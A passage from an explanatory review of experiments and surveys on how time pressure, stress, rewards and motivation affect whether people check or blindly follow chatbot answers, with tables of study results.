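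People's accounts of copying AI text don't match the paste logs. In the hurried group with continuous access, 26% described putting AI text directly into their essays, for example by letting the chatbot draft a paragraph. That is about 13 people, but only 3 of the 50 had pasted anything. With 30 minutes, at most 13.5% of people with continuous access described doing this. Copying under time pressure was more common according to these accounts but less common according to the logs. Some people may have retyped what they read, or the researchers may have classified the written answers too loosely.

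### Shared words and shared arguments

If people retype a chatbot's text, their essays should overlap with it. Zhi and colleagues measured this by matching each sentence in an essay with the chatbot sentence that shared the most words with it. Among people with chatbot access, overlap occurred in the essays of 64–72% of those under time pressure and 75–94% of those who were not. Where it occurred, the share of overlapping words was about the same with and without time pressure. It was 50.7% with pressure and 49.2% without for people with continuous access, and 38.8% and 36.0% for people with early access.

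Some of this overlap is shared vocabulary, which any single-word measure counts along with copying. The scores of people without AI can't be used to estimate how much, because they were zero only because there were no chatbot replies to compare with their essays. Comparing their essays with the chatbot's replies to other participants would give a fairer baseline.

One participant with late access and 30 minutes used the chatbot in a way that fell between pasting and independent writing. They wrote a draft, then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer. The reply contained the phrase "a clear end to ongoing obligations, possibly saving costs", and the final essay contained "a clear end to ongoing litigations and saving costs". The participant said they had used the reply to strengthen their argument, but it is unknown whether they also checked it against the documents.

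The researchers compared arguments as well as words. In an article for the University of Chicago, Fu quotes Zhi as saying that the team wondered whether people took the chatbot's arguments directly or were only inspired by them. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people without AI made an average of 2.10 more arguments. People with late access made 1.80 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them, while people with continuous access made only 0.07 more. Nearly all the arguments this last group gained from the extra time were ones the chatbot had also made.

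Part of this apparent dependence comes from how the researchers counted arguments. With continuous access, the chatbot's replies contained an average of 3.52 valid arguments in the short version and 6.73 in the long one. The more arguments the chatbot lists, the fewer are left for a participant to find alone. A participant who worked out an argument from the leaked estimate and later saw it in a reply would count as overlapping with the AI. Zhi and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reached the same arguments independently.

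### Reopening the documents

Opening a source document while writing is the closest thing to a check in this experiment. People opened more documents while writing when they had 30 minutes than under the shorter deadline, but the extra time made much less difference to people who had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, those with continuous access opened an average of 2.42 of the seven documents while writing, and those without AI opened 3.63.

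The gap can't come from a shortage of time, since both groups had half an hour. Opening a source was also easy, because the documents were on the same screen and the chatbot linked to them. On the cost–benefit account, people should have made such an easy check more often, unless they already thought the chatbot was almost certainly right.

These counts don't show how often people verified AI answers. People without AI had no AI answer to check when they opened the toxicity brochure, and people with AI may have opened it only for more detail. The late-access group had no replies to check until the last third of the task. To measure checking from the logs, researchers would have to match each claim in a reply to the document behind it and see whether the person opened that document before using the claim.

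Among participants with continuous access, 28.0% in the short version and 37.8% in the long one described using the chatbot for "verification and clarification". In this study, that means asking the chatbot to explain the documents or confirm a fact. This may be a useful way to test one's own ideas, but it doesn't check whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

### A chatbot with no planted errors

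The researchers planted no errors, and they never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document in their testing and pilots. The experiment therefore can't measure overreliance, only how much people depended on AI text that was, as far as anyone knows, accurate. A participant who used every reply unchecked would probably have put nothing false in the essay, and skipping checks would have led only to a narrower argument and a poorer memory of the sources.

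An accurate reply can still mislead by what it omits. If a participant asks about the clean-up costs and the chatbot draws only on Hallman's leaked estimate, a participant who checks the reply against that estimate will find nothing wrong. Zhi and colleagues argue that users need to judge whether the sources behind a reply are diverse and complete, as well as whether the reply is accurate. Judging the sources takes more time than looking up a fact, so a deadline might interfere with it more.

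The experiment also used a single scenario, online workers with little at stake, and a model much weaker than current ones. A current chatbot might give hurried writers a larger advantage and could shrink or remove the disadvantage for unhurried ones. According to Fu, Zhi wants to study high-stakes settings next, such as recruiters who use AI in hiring decisions.

### Other timed writing with chatbots

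Zhi and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on thinking and learning and found none that put chatbot users under time pressure. Their own result has not been replicated. The closest newer experiment, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), varied the wait for replies rather than the time allowed for the task. Its 240 participants did open-ended tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving an email to a friend, and waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each reply to begin. The wait made no clear difference to how they used the chatbot, including how they prompted it and copied and pasted.

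People who waited 2 seconds for the AI's replies rated them as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds, although the same model wrote them all. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. A slow reply may therefore seem to need less checking, even though the delay has nothing to do with its accuracy. But waiting for a reply isn't the same as running out of time, since someone with an hour to spare can wait 20 seconds without feeling pressure.

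Other experiments limited people's time but didn't vary the limit, so they can't show what a tighter one would do. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) gave everyone 20 minutes for a short story in one study and 9 minutes for a product pitch in another. *Timing Matters* (2025) varied when 60 writers got a chatbot during a task of about 20 minutes.

Time limits can also make it harder to measure how much people adopt from the AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) tried a time limit in a pilot with five people, but their texts were too short and superficial to judge this easily. The next round dropped the limit, but it also reworded the instructions and changed the incentives, so the limit may not have been the only cause of the short, superficial texts.

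*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that links a chatbot's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. Participants had about 20 minutes for each session of tasks. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint", and reported spending less time on checking than they otherwise would have. Nobody did the tasks without the limit, and the tool was slow, which used up some of the time.

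*Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) studied hackathons, events where teams build software against a deadline. Some participants normally asked the AI for small pieces of code that they could review, but under pressure they accepted larger pieces and reviewed them less closely. Others didn't know the field well enough to judge the code at all, so more time alone might not have helped them. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) reports that specialists also struggled. Its 12 AI researchers, working in teams, had 100 minutes to produce a research paper and found the AI's output difficult to verify and consolidate before the deadline. According to the paper, its design can't establish whether the pressure created this problem or only exposed it.

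Records from real deadlines are less clear than these accounts. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) analysed the logs of 885 students whose AI teaching assistant had a "See Solution" button. Weaker students left more of their work to the last day, but when students started was little related to whether they pressed the button, except that 65% of those who started on the first day never used it. Pressing the button is closer to consulting the AI than to trusting it, and the logs don't record what students did with the solution.

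An earlier analysis of reviews for AI conferences, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), estimated how much of the text ChatGPT had written or substantially changed. The estimate was slightly but consistently higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. Reviewers who submit close to the deadline may differ in other ways, including how willing they are to use ChatGPT when they have plenty of time.

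## Stress and the pressure to perform

A student who has a whole evening to spend on the Corn Laws may still be tense because her scholarship depends on the exam. Researchers have studied this kind of pressure by making mistakes more consequential, by putting people under stress before giving them advice, and by asking students how stressed they are and how much they use AI.

### Losing money for wrong answers

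Haduong and Smith chose a task that people have little personal reason to care about. Their 302 US participants judged whether each of 24 positive hotel reviews was genuine or a fake by a paid writer, before and after seeing the AI's answer. People are right only about 55% of the time on this task, barely better than chance. After two practice reviews, participants got no feedback on whether they were right.

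Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three conditions, in random order:

- Baseline: they earned 50 cents for each right answer.
- Payment pressure: they earned 50 cents for each right answer and lost 80 cents for each wrong one.
- Time pressure: they earned 50 cents for each right answer they gave within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing 80 cents was substantial. Someone who is right 55% of the time would gain an average of 27.5 cents per review in the baseline condition but lose an average of 8.5 cents per review under payment pressure. But the researchers guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour, which limited their actual losses.

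The form of the advice also varied. One group of 99 people saw only the AI's verdict. For another 102, the software used a method called LIME to highlight the words that had counted towards the verdict. These highlights could be baffling, since even "is" could count as a sign of a genuine review. The remaining 101 people got a short written explanation from ChatGPT, which hadn't made the judgment. Haduong and Smith gave ChatGPT the verdict to justify, and it could have justified the opposite verdict for the same review.

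They measured relative AI reliance (switching to the AI's advice when it was right) and relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong). The table compares both with the baseline condition. Asterisks mark the statistically significant changes.

| Explanation | Outcome | Payment pressure | Time pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Switching to right advice | Little change | Little change |
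| | Keeping a right answer | Fell by 6% | Fell |
| Highlighted words | Switching to right advice | Rose | Fell |
| | Keeping a right answer | No change | Fell |
| ChatGPT's text | Switching to right advice | Fell by 5% | Fell* |
| | Keeping a right answer | Fell by 8%* | Fell* |

Payment pressure therefore clearly reduced appropriate reliance only for people who read ChatGPT's explanations, and on only one of the two measures. Each person's scores also depend on few reviews. In each condition the AI was wrong on four of the eight reviews, and a typical participant would have started with the right answer on about two of those. The group with ChatGPT's explanations had also done well in the baseline condition, and if luck inflated those scores, pressure didn't cause all of the fall.

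A statistical model that combined all the groups linked pressure with about 15% lower relative self-reliance, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 28%, but found no clear effect on relative AI reliance. The model has a single term for both kinds of pressure, so it can't separate the effect of the threat of losing money from that of time pressure. Having money at stake didn't help in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment either, where the AI's bad advice lowered accuracy by about as much with payments as without.

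### Why more time did not mean better checking

Under payment pressure, people spent about 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on their final decision. Haduong and Smith had predicted that the threat would make people more careful, and the extra time suggests that it did. (The exact increase is uncertain, because the paper also gives an average of about 30 seconds per review for both the baseline and payment conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% rise.)

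Most of this extra effort came before the AI's verdict appeared, so participants can't have spent it checking the verdict. It could still have helped them form a better answer of their own to compare with the AI's, but they had only the review to consult, and their methods were poor. In a survey afterwards, 24 participants said they had looked at grammar, typos and punctuation, and 23 at how specific the review was. Eight had tried to sense human emotion in the text, apparently assuming that a machine had written the fakes, although people had written all of them.

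According to the cost–benefit account of checking, the threat made more effort worthwhile by raising the loss from an error, but it didn't raise the chance that the effort would catch the error. ChatGPT's explanations may even have lowered that chance. In one of them, ChatGPT called a review deceptive because it "overly praises the hotel" without mentioning any downsides. Every review in the experiment was positive, so this criticism would also fit many genuine ones, and a worried participant who reread the explanation might only have become more convinced.

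Under payment pressure, participants switched to right advice less often and kept fewer of their own right answers, which means they became worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith suspect that the pressure made people more sceptical of the AI. Scepticism would explain the first change but not the second, because sceptical people should have kept more of their own right answers. Anxious second-guessing would fit the results better, since people who doubt both themselves and the AI will drop some right answers and keep some wrong ones. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

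Under time pressure, participants took only about 20 of the 30 seconds they had for each review. Haduong and Smith conclude that anxiety about the clock made them rush and lean on the AI, and one participant reported that they "just went with" the AI's decision in the timed cases. But if most participants had simply followed the AI more, they would have switched to its right answers more often, and with ChatGPT's explanations they did so less often.

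Unlike these participants, a student with a textbook can look up some answers. If fear of failing makes her spend another five minutes on the date of the Corn Laws' repeal, she can find that it was 1846. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when she judges something she can't look up, such as whether a chatbot's interpretation of Peel's motives is sound.

### Experiments that induce stress

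Haduong and Smith describe their hurried participants as stressed but didn't measure stress. Other researchers induce stress deliberately and confirm it with mood ratings or bodily signs, such as heart rate, sweating or the hormone cortisol. A standard method is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview. According to *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015), the test makes people feel judged by others, a threat that tends to raise cortisol. Ice-cold water, the threat of an electric shock, noise and heavy mental load can also induce stress.

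Stress could make people either more or less likely to accept an AI answer without checking it. Margittai and colleagues (2016) proposed that stress hormones shift people towards fast, automatic thinking, which would make a fluent answer easier to accept. But stress can also make people more vigilant. *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* (Yang, Zhu and Rau, 2026) cites earlier studies in which stress reduced people's trust in intelligent systems and their reliance on them.

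McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, combined the mock interview with AI advice. They randomly assigned participants to different levels of stress and paid some of them for good performance. Participants then had to learn a pattern over many rounds, with advice from a reliable or an unreliable AI partner, which swapped every ten rounds. Both stress and payment affected how people relied on the reliable partner, and payment had the stronger effect. Reliance on the unreliable partner changed less, if at all, so the experiment gives little evidence that stress makes people accept more bad advice.

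People took longer to reject the reliable partner's advice than to accept it, and participants who were both stressed and paid decided most slowly. McGuire and Bernkopf take this as a sign of more deliberate thinking. It could also be hesitation, because a person torn between two answers takes longer even without examining either more closely.

Yang and colleagues induced stress by having 36 people read about a COVID-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. The scenarios were mild, moderate or severe, with 12 people in each group. In the severe group, negative mood and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) both rose, which confirms that they were stressed. Everyone then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to stock, and could change each choice after seeing an AI adviser's recommendation.

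The most stressed group trusted the AI adviser less than the least stressed group did, at 3.7 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale, but didn't accept its advice significantly less often. When choosing supplies for a group, the most stressed people switched to the AI's choice in 55% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, compared with 30% for the least stressed. One of the most stressed people said they had felt unsure of themselves and assumed that an algorithm must choose better. But each group had only 12 people, and based on the standard deviations, the gap of 25 percentage points is uncertain by about 29 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance.

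The researchers also recorded activity at 19 sites at the front of the brain. In the most stressed group, the number of active sites fell from nine when people chose alone to four when they had the AI's advice. In the least stressed group, it rose from three to seven. Yang and colleagues connect the drop with the stressed group's lower trust, though it might instead mean that stressed people stop thinking once advice arrives. A count of active sites is a crude way to compare such small groups. The choices also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether stress made people accept errors.

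Studies of mental load and noise add little. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a student thesis, found no significant effect of mental load on how often people took advice from ChatGPT or from another person. But the load consisted of time limits and always came in the second half of the experiment, so practice or fatigue could have hidden an effect. In *The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress*, participants worked alongside automated agents under time pressure and distracting noise. They focused narrowly on immediate concerns and had difficulty considering several options. This is the closest result here on how people search for information, but the paper attributes the narrowing to the agents. The agents also did the same tasks as the participants, so they weren't giving them answers to check.

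### When stress makes a check fail

Stress may also affect how well people check, even if they check as often as before. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski had 42 students make decisions with objectively right answers, once after a mock interview and once in a calm condition. Higher cortisol was associated with worse decisions and a stronger feeling of being short of time. According to Open Forum's summary of the study for general readers, *How does stress affect decision making?*, however, stress had little or no effect until it was combined with time pressure.

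Both descriptions can be right, because the mock interview doesn't raise everyone's cortisol equally. The effect may be small on average but larger among those whose cortisol rises most. The comparison by cortisol is weaker evidence of cause, however, because the researchers could assign students to an interview but couldn't control how much their cortisol rose, and people whose cortisol rises sharply may also differ in other ways.

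No AI was involved, but comparing a chatbot's paragraph with a textbook is also a task with a right answer. If stress and a deadline together make people worse at such tasks, a stressed student could open the textbook to the right page and still miss that its dates differ from the chatbot's.

None of these experiments measured whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They offer some evidence that stress can lower trust without changing acceptance, and that it can impair difficult decisions, but they don't establish that stressed people check less or accept more errors. *Stress-Triggered Automation Reliance*, a planned experiment that is more relevant, will measure compliance and error detection. It predicts that stress will raise compliance, especially when people believe the system is an AI. A fuller test would stress half the participants with a mock interview, give everyone a folder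 of sources and a chatbot with planted errors, and log which sources they open.

### Surveys of stressed students

Students who feel more pressure report using AI more. Abbas and colleagues surveyed 494 university students three times, one to two weeks apart (Dolan, 2024, *ChatGPT linked to declining academic performance and memory loss in new study*). They first asked about workload and time pressure, then about ChatGPT use, and finally about procrastination, memory and grades. Heavier workloads and more time pressure in the first survey predicted more ChatGPT use in the second. Students who were more sensitive to the quality of their work used ChatGPT about as much as others.

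Three similar surveys asked students to rate their agreement with statements. *Differentiation under pressure* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied graduate students in China. *Academic involution atmosphere and AI dependence among university students* (Fu, 2026) looked at "involution", a competition in which Chinese students put in ever more effort for shrinking returns. *Problematic reliance on generative AI among university students* (Liu and Hou, 2026) asked about overuse and difficulty cutting back.

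| Survey | Students | Pressure | Outcome | Correlation | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 1,157 | Time pressure (3 statements) | AI dependence (18 statements) | .507 | 0.393 |
| Fu | 500 | Academic stress (7 statements) | AI dependence (5 statements) | .598 | 0.574 |
| Liu and Hou | 242 | Academic stress (4 statements) | Problematic reliance (4 statements) | .435 | 0.230 |

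The correlations are easier to compare than the coefficients, which adjust for different variables in each survey. The correlations imply that pressure accounts statistically for roughly a fifth to a third of the variation in dependence between students. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' survey, each extra point of time pressure on a five-point scale went with about 0.39 points more dependence.

In *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?*, Liu, Zhuang and Wang (2026) studied dependence closer to a real task by surveying 229 students immediately after they wrote a graded literature review in class. Academic stress was again significantly related to dependence. The study measured dependence with seven questionnaire statements, such as "I would feel anxious if I were forbidden to use AI tools", although it could have drawn on the AI-generated text that students had to mark in their reviews.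 In interviews, students said they knew the risks of AI but used it anyway, partly because of stress and partly because it was efficient and their classmates used it.

### Dependence is not the same as failing to check

A student who asks a chatbot ten questions a week and checks five of the answers might ask twenty in exam week and check ten. She would probably score higher on use and perhaps on dependence, but she would still be checking half the answers. Another student might ask one question, paste in the answer unread and score as barely dependent. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, which linked strain at work with complacent use, at least included questions about careless behaviour.

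Liu, Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that dependence on AI is a poor measure of how little students scrutinize its answers. Students who rated themselves higher on critical thinking reported more dependence (a correlation of .305), perhaps because careful thinkers find more uses for AI. But time pressure also correlated positively with critical thinking (.339) and creativity (.319), and it would be surprising if being rushed made students more creative. Some students may agree with statements more readily than others, which would inflate all of these correlations, including the one between time pressure and dependence.

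Similar wording can inflate them too. One of Fu's statements about stress is "I have trouble completing course requirements on time", and one about dependence is "Without AI support, I find it difficult to accomplish academic tasks". A student who struggles with her course could agree with both, even if stress had not changed how she uses a chatbot.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues estimate that anxiety about research accounts for 41% of the link between time pressure and dependence, and the belief that AI improves performance accounts for 27%. These estimates rest on the assumption that pressure comes first. Students may instead become anxious because they can't work without AI, and a single survey can't rule this out, however well it measures dependence. Liu and Hou's results don't fit well with the idea that students turn to AI for emotional relief, because using it to manage their mood was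 not significantly linked to problematic reliance once other factors were included.

The three waves in Abbas and colleagues' survey help only a little in showing whether pressure leads students to use ChatGPT. The researchers asked about pressure before they asked about use, but they didn't measure use in the first wave, so they can't tell whether students under pressure increased their use or had always used it heavily. Heavier users later reported more procrastination, which suggests one way that use could cause pressure instead. A student who has let a chatbot write her notes all term may be stressed before the exam because she has learned so little.

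## Low motivation, rewards and the willingness to think

Most people could multiply 1,347 by 12 on paper, but few would do it without a reason. Nave uses this example in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026). He suggests that people would do the multiplication for $100 or if they enjoyed arithmetic, and that hard thinking often depends more on incentive or enjoyment than on ability. Checking a chatbot's answer may be similar. If people skip checks because they don't care enough, rewards should make them check more, and people who enjoy thinking should check more even without a reward.

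### Money and feedback together

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people recruited online the same kind of trick questions as before, with an optional chatbot that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For each right answer, they paid 238 of them $0.20 and entered them in a $20 lottery. They also told this group after every question whether their answer was right. The other 212 got no bonuses or feedback.

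| Outcome | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow rate, wrong answers | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Follow rate, right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Overrides of wrong answers more than doubled, from 20.0% to 42.3%, and people also followed more of the right answers. The gap between how often they followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones grew from about 8 percentage points to about 35, so they had become much better at telling the two apart. When they rejected a wrong answer, they usually found the right one. In the pooled analysis, people with bonuses and feedback made about seven successful overrides for every failed one, whereas people under time pressure failed more often than they succeeded.

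But they still followed most of the wrong answers. When they had access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers, they got 45.5% of the questions right, about 19 points less than on the question they answered without it. People also didn't seem to sense when the chatbot had misled them, since across both groups their confidence in an answer was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Under the cost–benefit rule, money raises the loss from an error, while feedback changes people's estimate of how likely an error is. Someone who thought the chatbot got one answer in ten wrong, and learns that it gets half wrong, has five times as much to gain from checking, even if they care no more than before. Feedback also shows people that the questions have a catch. An employer who paid for accuracy but never told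 people which answers were wrong might therefore see a much smaller effect.

A cleaner experiment would have four groups, given money, feedback, both or neither. The existing data might hint at the effect of money alone, because nobody had received feedback when they answered their first question. But only about 100 people would have consulted a chatbot that was wrong on that question, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

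It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from scrutinizing the chatbot's answers. Overrides of wrong answers rose by 22.3 points, and accuracy without the chatbot rose by 21.8. People may have solved more of the puzzles themselves and rejected the chatbot's answer when it differed from their own. Solving a puzzle yourself is a good way to check the chatbot's answer, but a student can't work out the year the Corn Laws were repealed by thinking harder. She has to look it up, and Study 3 doesn't show whether a bonus would make her do that.

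### Money without feedback

Experiments that changed only the pay have had mixed results. In the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a much larger bonus reduced overreliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy didn't significantly raise the overall accuracy of human raters with AI assistance and didn't appear to reduce their overreliance, though it did seem to help on harder examples.

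In the image experiment by Holstein and colleagues, bonuses for independent work changed behaviour much more. People without such a bonus accepted the AI's suggestion outright for 50.5% of images. With the flat bonus, the figure was 13.0%, and with the bonus targeted at images on which the AI was unsure, it was 19.9%. (These averages give more weight to people who behaved consistently, which is probably why 13.0% is lower than the flat-bonus group's rate for any single type of image, 15% to 30%.)

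Accuracy barely changed, though. It was 64.3% without a bonus for independent work, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Both bonuses also made people accept fewer suggestions on images where the AI did better than people. The flat bonus reduced acceptance of these suggestions from 73.4% to 29.7%.

Some people also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve the image themselves, then submitting the AI's answer and collecting the extra money. People chose to solve an image but gave the AI's answer in 45.4% of cases with the flat bonus and 17.3% without one. Some of them must really have agreed with the AI, but participants also described choosing this option just for the money. A teacher who gave marks for "checking the chatbot" could run into the same problem, since students can open a textbook without reading it.

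### Giving up "I don't know"

People who can't check an answer, or don't want to, can still avoid an error by admitting they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether a chatbot makes them less willing to do this.

Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. From the second experiment (1b) onwards, the researchers used wrong answers saved from the model, so that everyone who asked received a reply.

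In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Studies 3 and 4, they saw a reminder of this on every question. Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

| Study | Rewards and penalties | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
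| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI almost never answered "I don't know", whether or not they had to ask for its answer. Without rewards, they answered more questions than people without the AI but got only 9.2% right on average, compared with 27.5%. Some of them must therefore have given up right answers that they would have known or guessed without it. In Study 2, confidence without rewards averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it.

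The marking may have widened the accuracy gap a little. One question asked what vehicle a character drives, and the markers accepted "a car", so a vague guess could earn a point. Someone who copied the AI's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, presumably got none.

Rewards and penalties made people rely on the AI less. In Study 2, people consulted it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and in Study 3 on 4.53 instead of 5.27. Accuracy with the AI rose by five to seven points in each of the three studies. In Study 4, everyone saw the AI's answer, so people must have rejected it more often. Rewards didn't improve accuracy without the AI in Studies 3 and 4, which suggests that people with the AI gained mainly by ignoring bad advice.

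Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of rewards on "I don't know" answers, but they found no clear sign of this. In Study 3, rewards raised the share of these answers by about nine percentage points without the AI and six with it. Even with rewards, people who had the AI got 16% of answers right, said "I don't know" to 8% and got the remaining 76% wrong. They gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without the AI.

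The people who lost money this way may have cared about the money. In Study 2, people with both the AI and rewards were 73.5% confident on average. Someone with a 73.5% chance of being right would gain nearly 5 cents on average by answering, so answering made sense by their own estimate. They were wrong about how reliable the AI was, and a larger reward doesn't directly correct that mistake.

### What an AI that is always wrong can show

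Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't have been sensible reliance on an accurate chatbot, because the AI they used was nearly always wrong. They chose it to rule out this explanation, since it is sensible to say "I don't know" less often when a chatbot that is usually right is available.

This is true of the results but not necessarily of the decisions. The participants didn't know that the AI was nearly always wrong, and they got no feedback on its answers. Many had probably used chatbots that usually answer simple factual questions correctly. A person who trusts a normally reliable source may have made a reasonable choice, even if the source happens to be wrong that time.

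The design shows that people can adopt an available AI answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know or answered correctly, and that small rewards only partly prevent this. It can't show how well people tell right AI answers from wrong ones, because almost none of the AI's answers were right. Anything that made people ignore the AI, including blanket distrust, would have raised their accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, by contrast, people followed right answers more often, whereas blanket distrust would have lowered that rate.

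The experiments also can't show whether people are better or worse off with an ordinary chatbot. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the questions, all three failed the one about the vehicle but were often right on the others. With one of these models, participants might have said "I don't know" just as rarely and got more answers right than people working alone. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested an AI that is usually right. They also didn't record whether participants looked the answers up elsewhere, so the experiments measure how willing people were to answer and whether they accepted the AI's answers, but not whether they checked them.

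### People who enjoy thinking

Rewards are meant to make people care more, but people also differ in how willing they are to think. Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, with five questionnaire statements. They also measured trust in AI with three statements and reasoning ability with a two-minute test. In a pooled analysis, they related each measure to what people did after consulting a chatbot that was wrong.

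| One standard deviation higher on | Odds of following the wrong answer rather than successfully overriding it | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in AI | multiplied by 4.36 | 2.95 to 6.46 |
| Need for cognition | multiplied by 0.46 | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| Reasoning ability | multiplied by 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

Across the studies, people followed a wrong AI answer about 3.7 times for every time they successfully overrode one. These estimates imply that the ratio would be roughly 16 for a person with higher trust, 1.7 for one with a higher need for cognition (enjoyment of thinking) and 1.4 for one with better reasoning. The estimated effect of reasoning ability was at least as large as that of need for cognition, so ability seems to matter too, even on puzzles that require only simple arithmetic.

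Need for cognition has a less clear effect in the individual studies. In Study 1, people who scored higher consulted the chatbot less, but once they had consulted it, they weren't reliably less likely to follow its wrong answers (odds ratio 0.74, 95% interval 0.36 to 1.51). The pooled measure also leaves out failed overrides, so it partly reflects how good people are at finding the right answer. The results are consistent with high scorers scrutinizing the chatbot more, but also with their being better at this kind of question, since people who enjoy puzzles may have had more practice at them.

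The link with trust is also hard to interpret. Participants filled in the questionnaires after the task, so someone who had just followed the chatbot seven times may have reported more trust as a result. Reasoning test scores are less of a concern, since following a chatbot for a few minutes is unlikely to change them much.

### Students who don't value the subject

Low motivation can also be specific to a subject. In *How Motivation Relates to Generative AI Use* (Pan, Glick and Xu, 2026), 6,793 students in the last two years of public high school in Chihuahua, Mexico, rated their own ability in mathematics and writing and how much they valued each subject. All of them had used generative AI. A clustering method sorted them into three groups for each subject: "Confident" students, who rated both their ability and the subject's value highly; "Aspirational" students, who valued the subject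 but doubted their ability; and "Disengaged" students, who gave low ratings for both.

Disengaged students reported copying mathematics answers directly from AI most often. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always), they averaged 2.69, compared with 2.53 for Aspirational students and 2.18 for Confident students. Both differences from the Disengaged group are statistically significant, but the gap between Disengaged and Aspirational students is small. Both of these groups lacked confidence and differed mainly in how much they valued mathematics. The gap between Aspirational and Confident students, who both valued mathematics, is about twice as large. Copying may therefore have more to do with low confidence than with not valuing mathematics, although the groups didn't match exactly on either measure.

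Disengaged students asked for step-by-step guides in mathematics about as often as Aspirational students did (2.80 and 2.81), so they didn't only look for shortcuts. For most writing tasks, they used AI less than the other students did. A student who cares little about an essay may not bother to ask a chatbot for help, so low motivation can lead students to consult AI less as well as copy from it more.

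The survey doesn't show whether students checked what they copied. Students reported how often they used AI to verify solutions in mathematics, but that usually means having the AI check the student's work. The data are also self-reported, and Disengaged students may have been less embarrassed than others to admit copying.

### When AI lowers motivation

Using a chatbot may also change how motivated people are. Tran, Harper and Price (2026), in *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, interviewed 13 engineering students on an introductory programming course. Nearly all said they preferred to learn through effort, but nearly all also felt tempted to take shortcuts with AI. When AI could finish an assignment quickly, they questioned whether it was worth spending hours on it themselves. These students already cared about learning, so telling them that it matters would probably not have helped much.

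Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how AI help affects later effort. In three experiments with 1,222 people, they randomly assigned participants to work on practice problems either with the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar or without AI. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried the same three test problems unaided. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, most of it practice. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

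| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (fractions) | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 (fractions) | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 (reading) | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer test problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although in Experiment 2 that difference could easily be due to chance.

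The large effect in Experiment 1 is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but those with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. Experiment 2 fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

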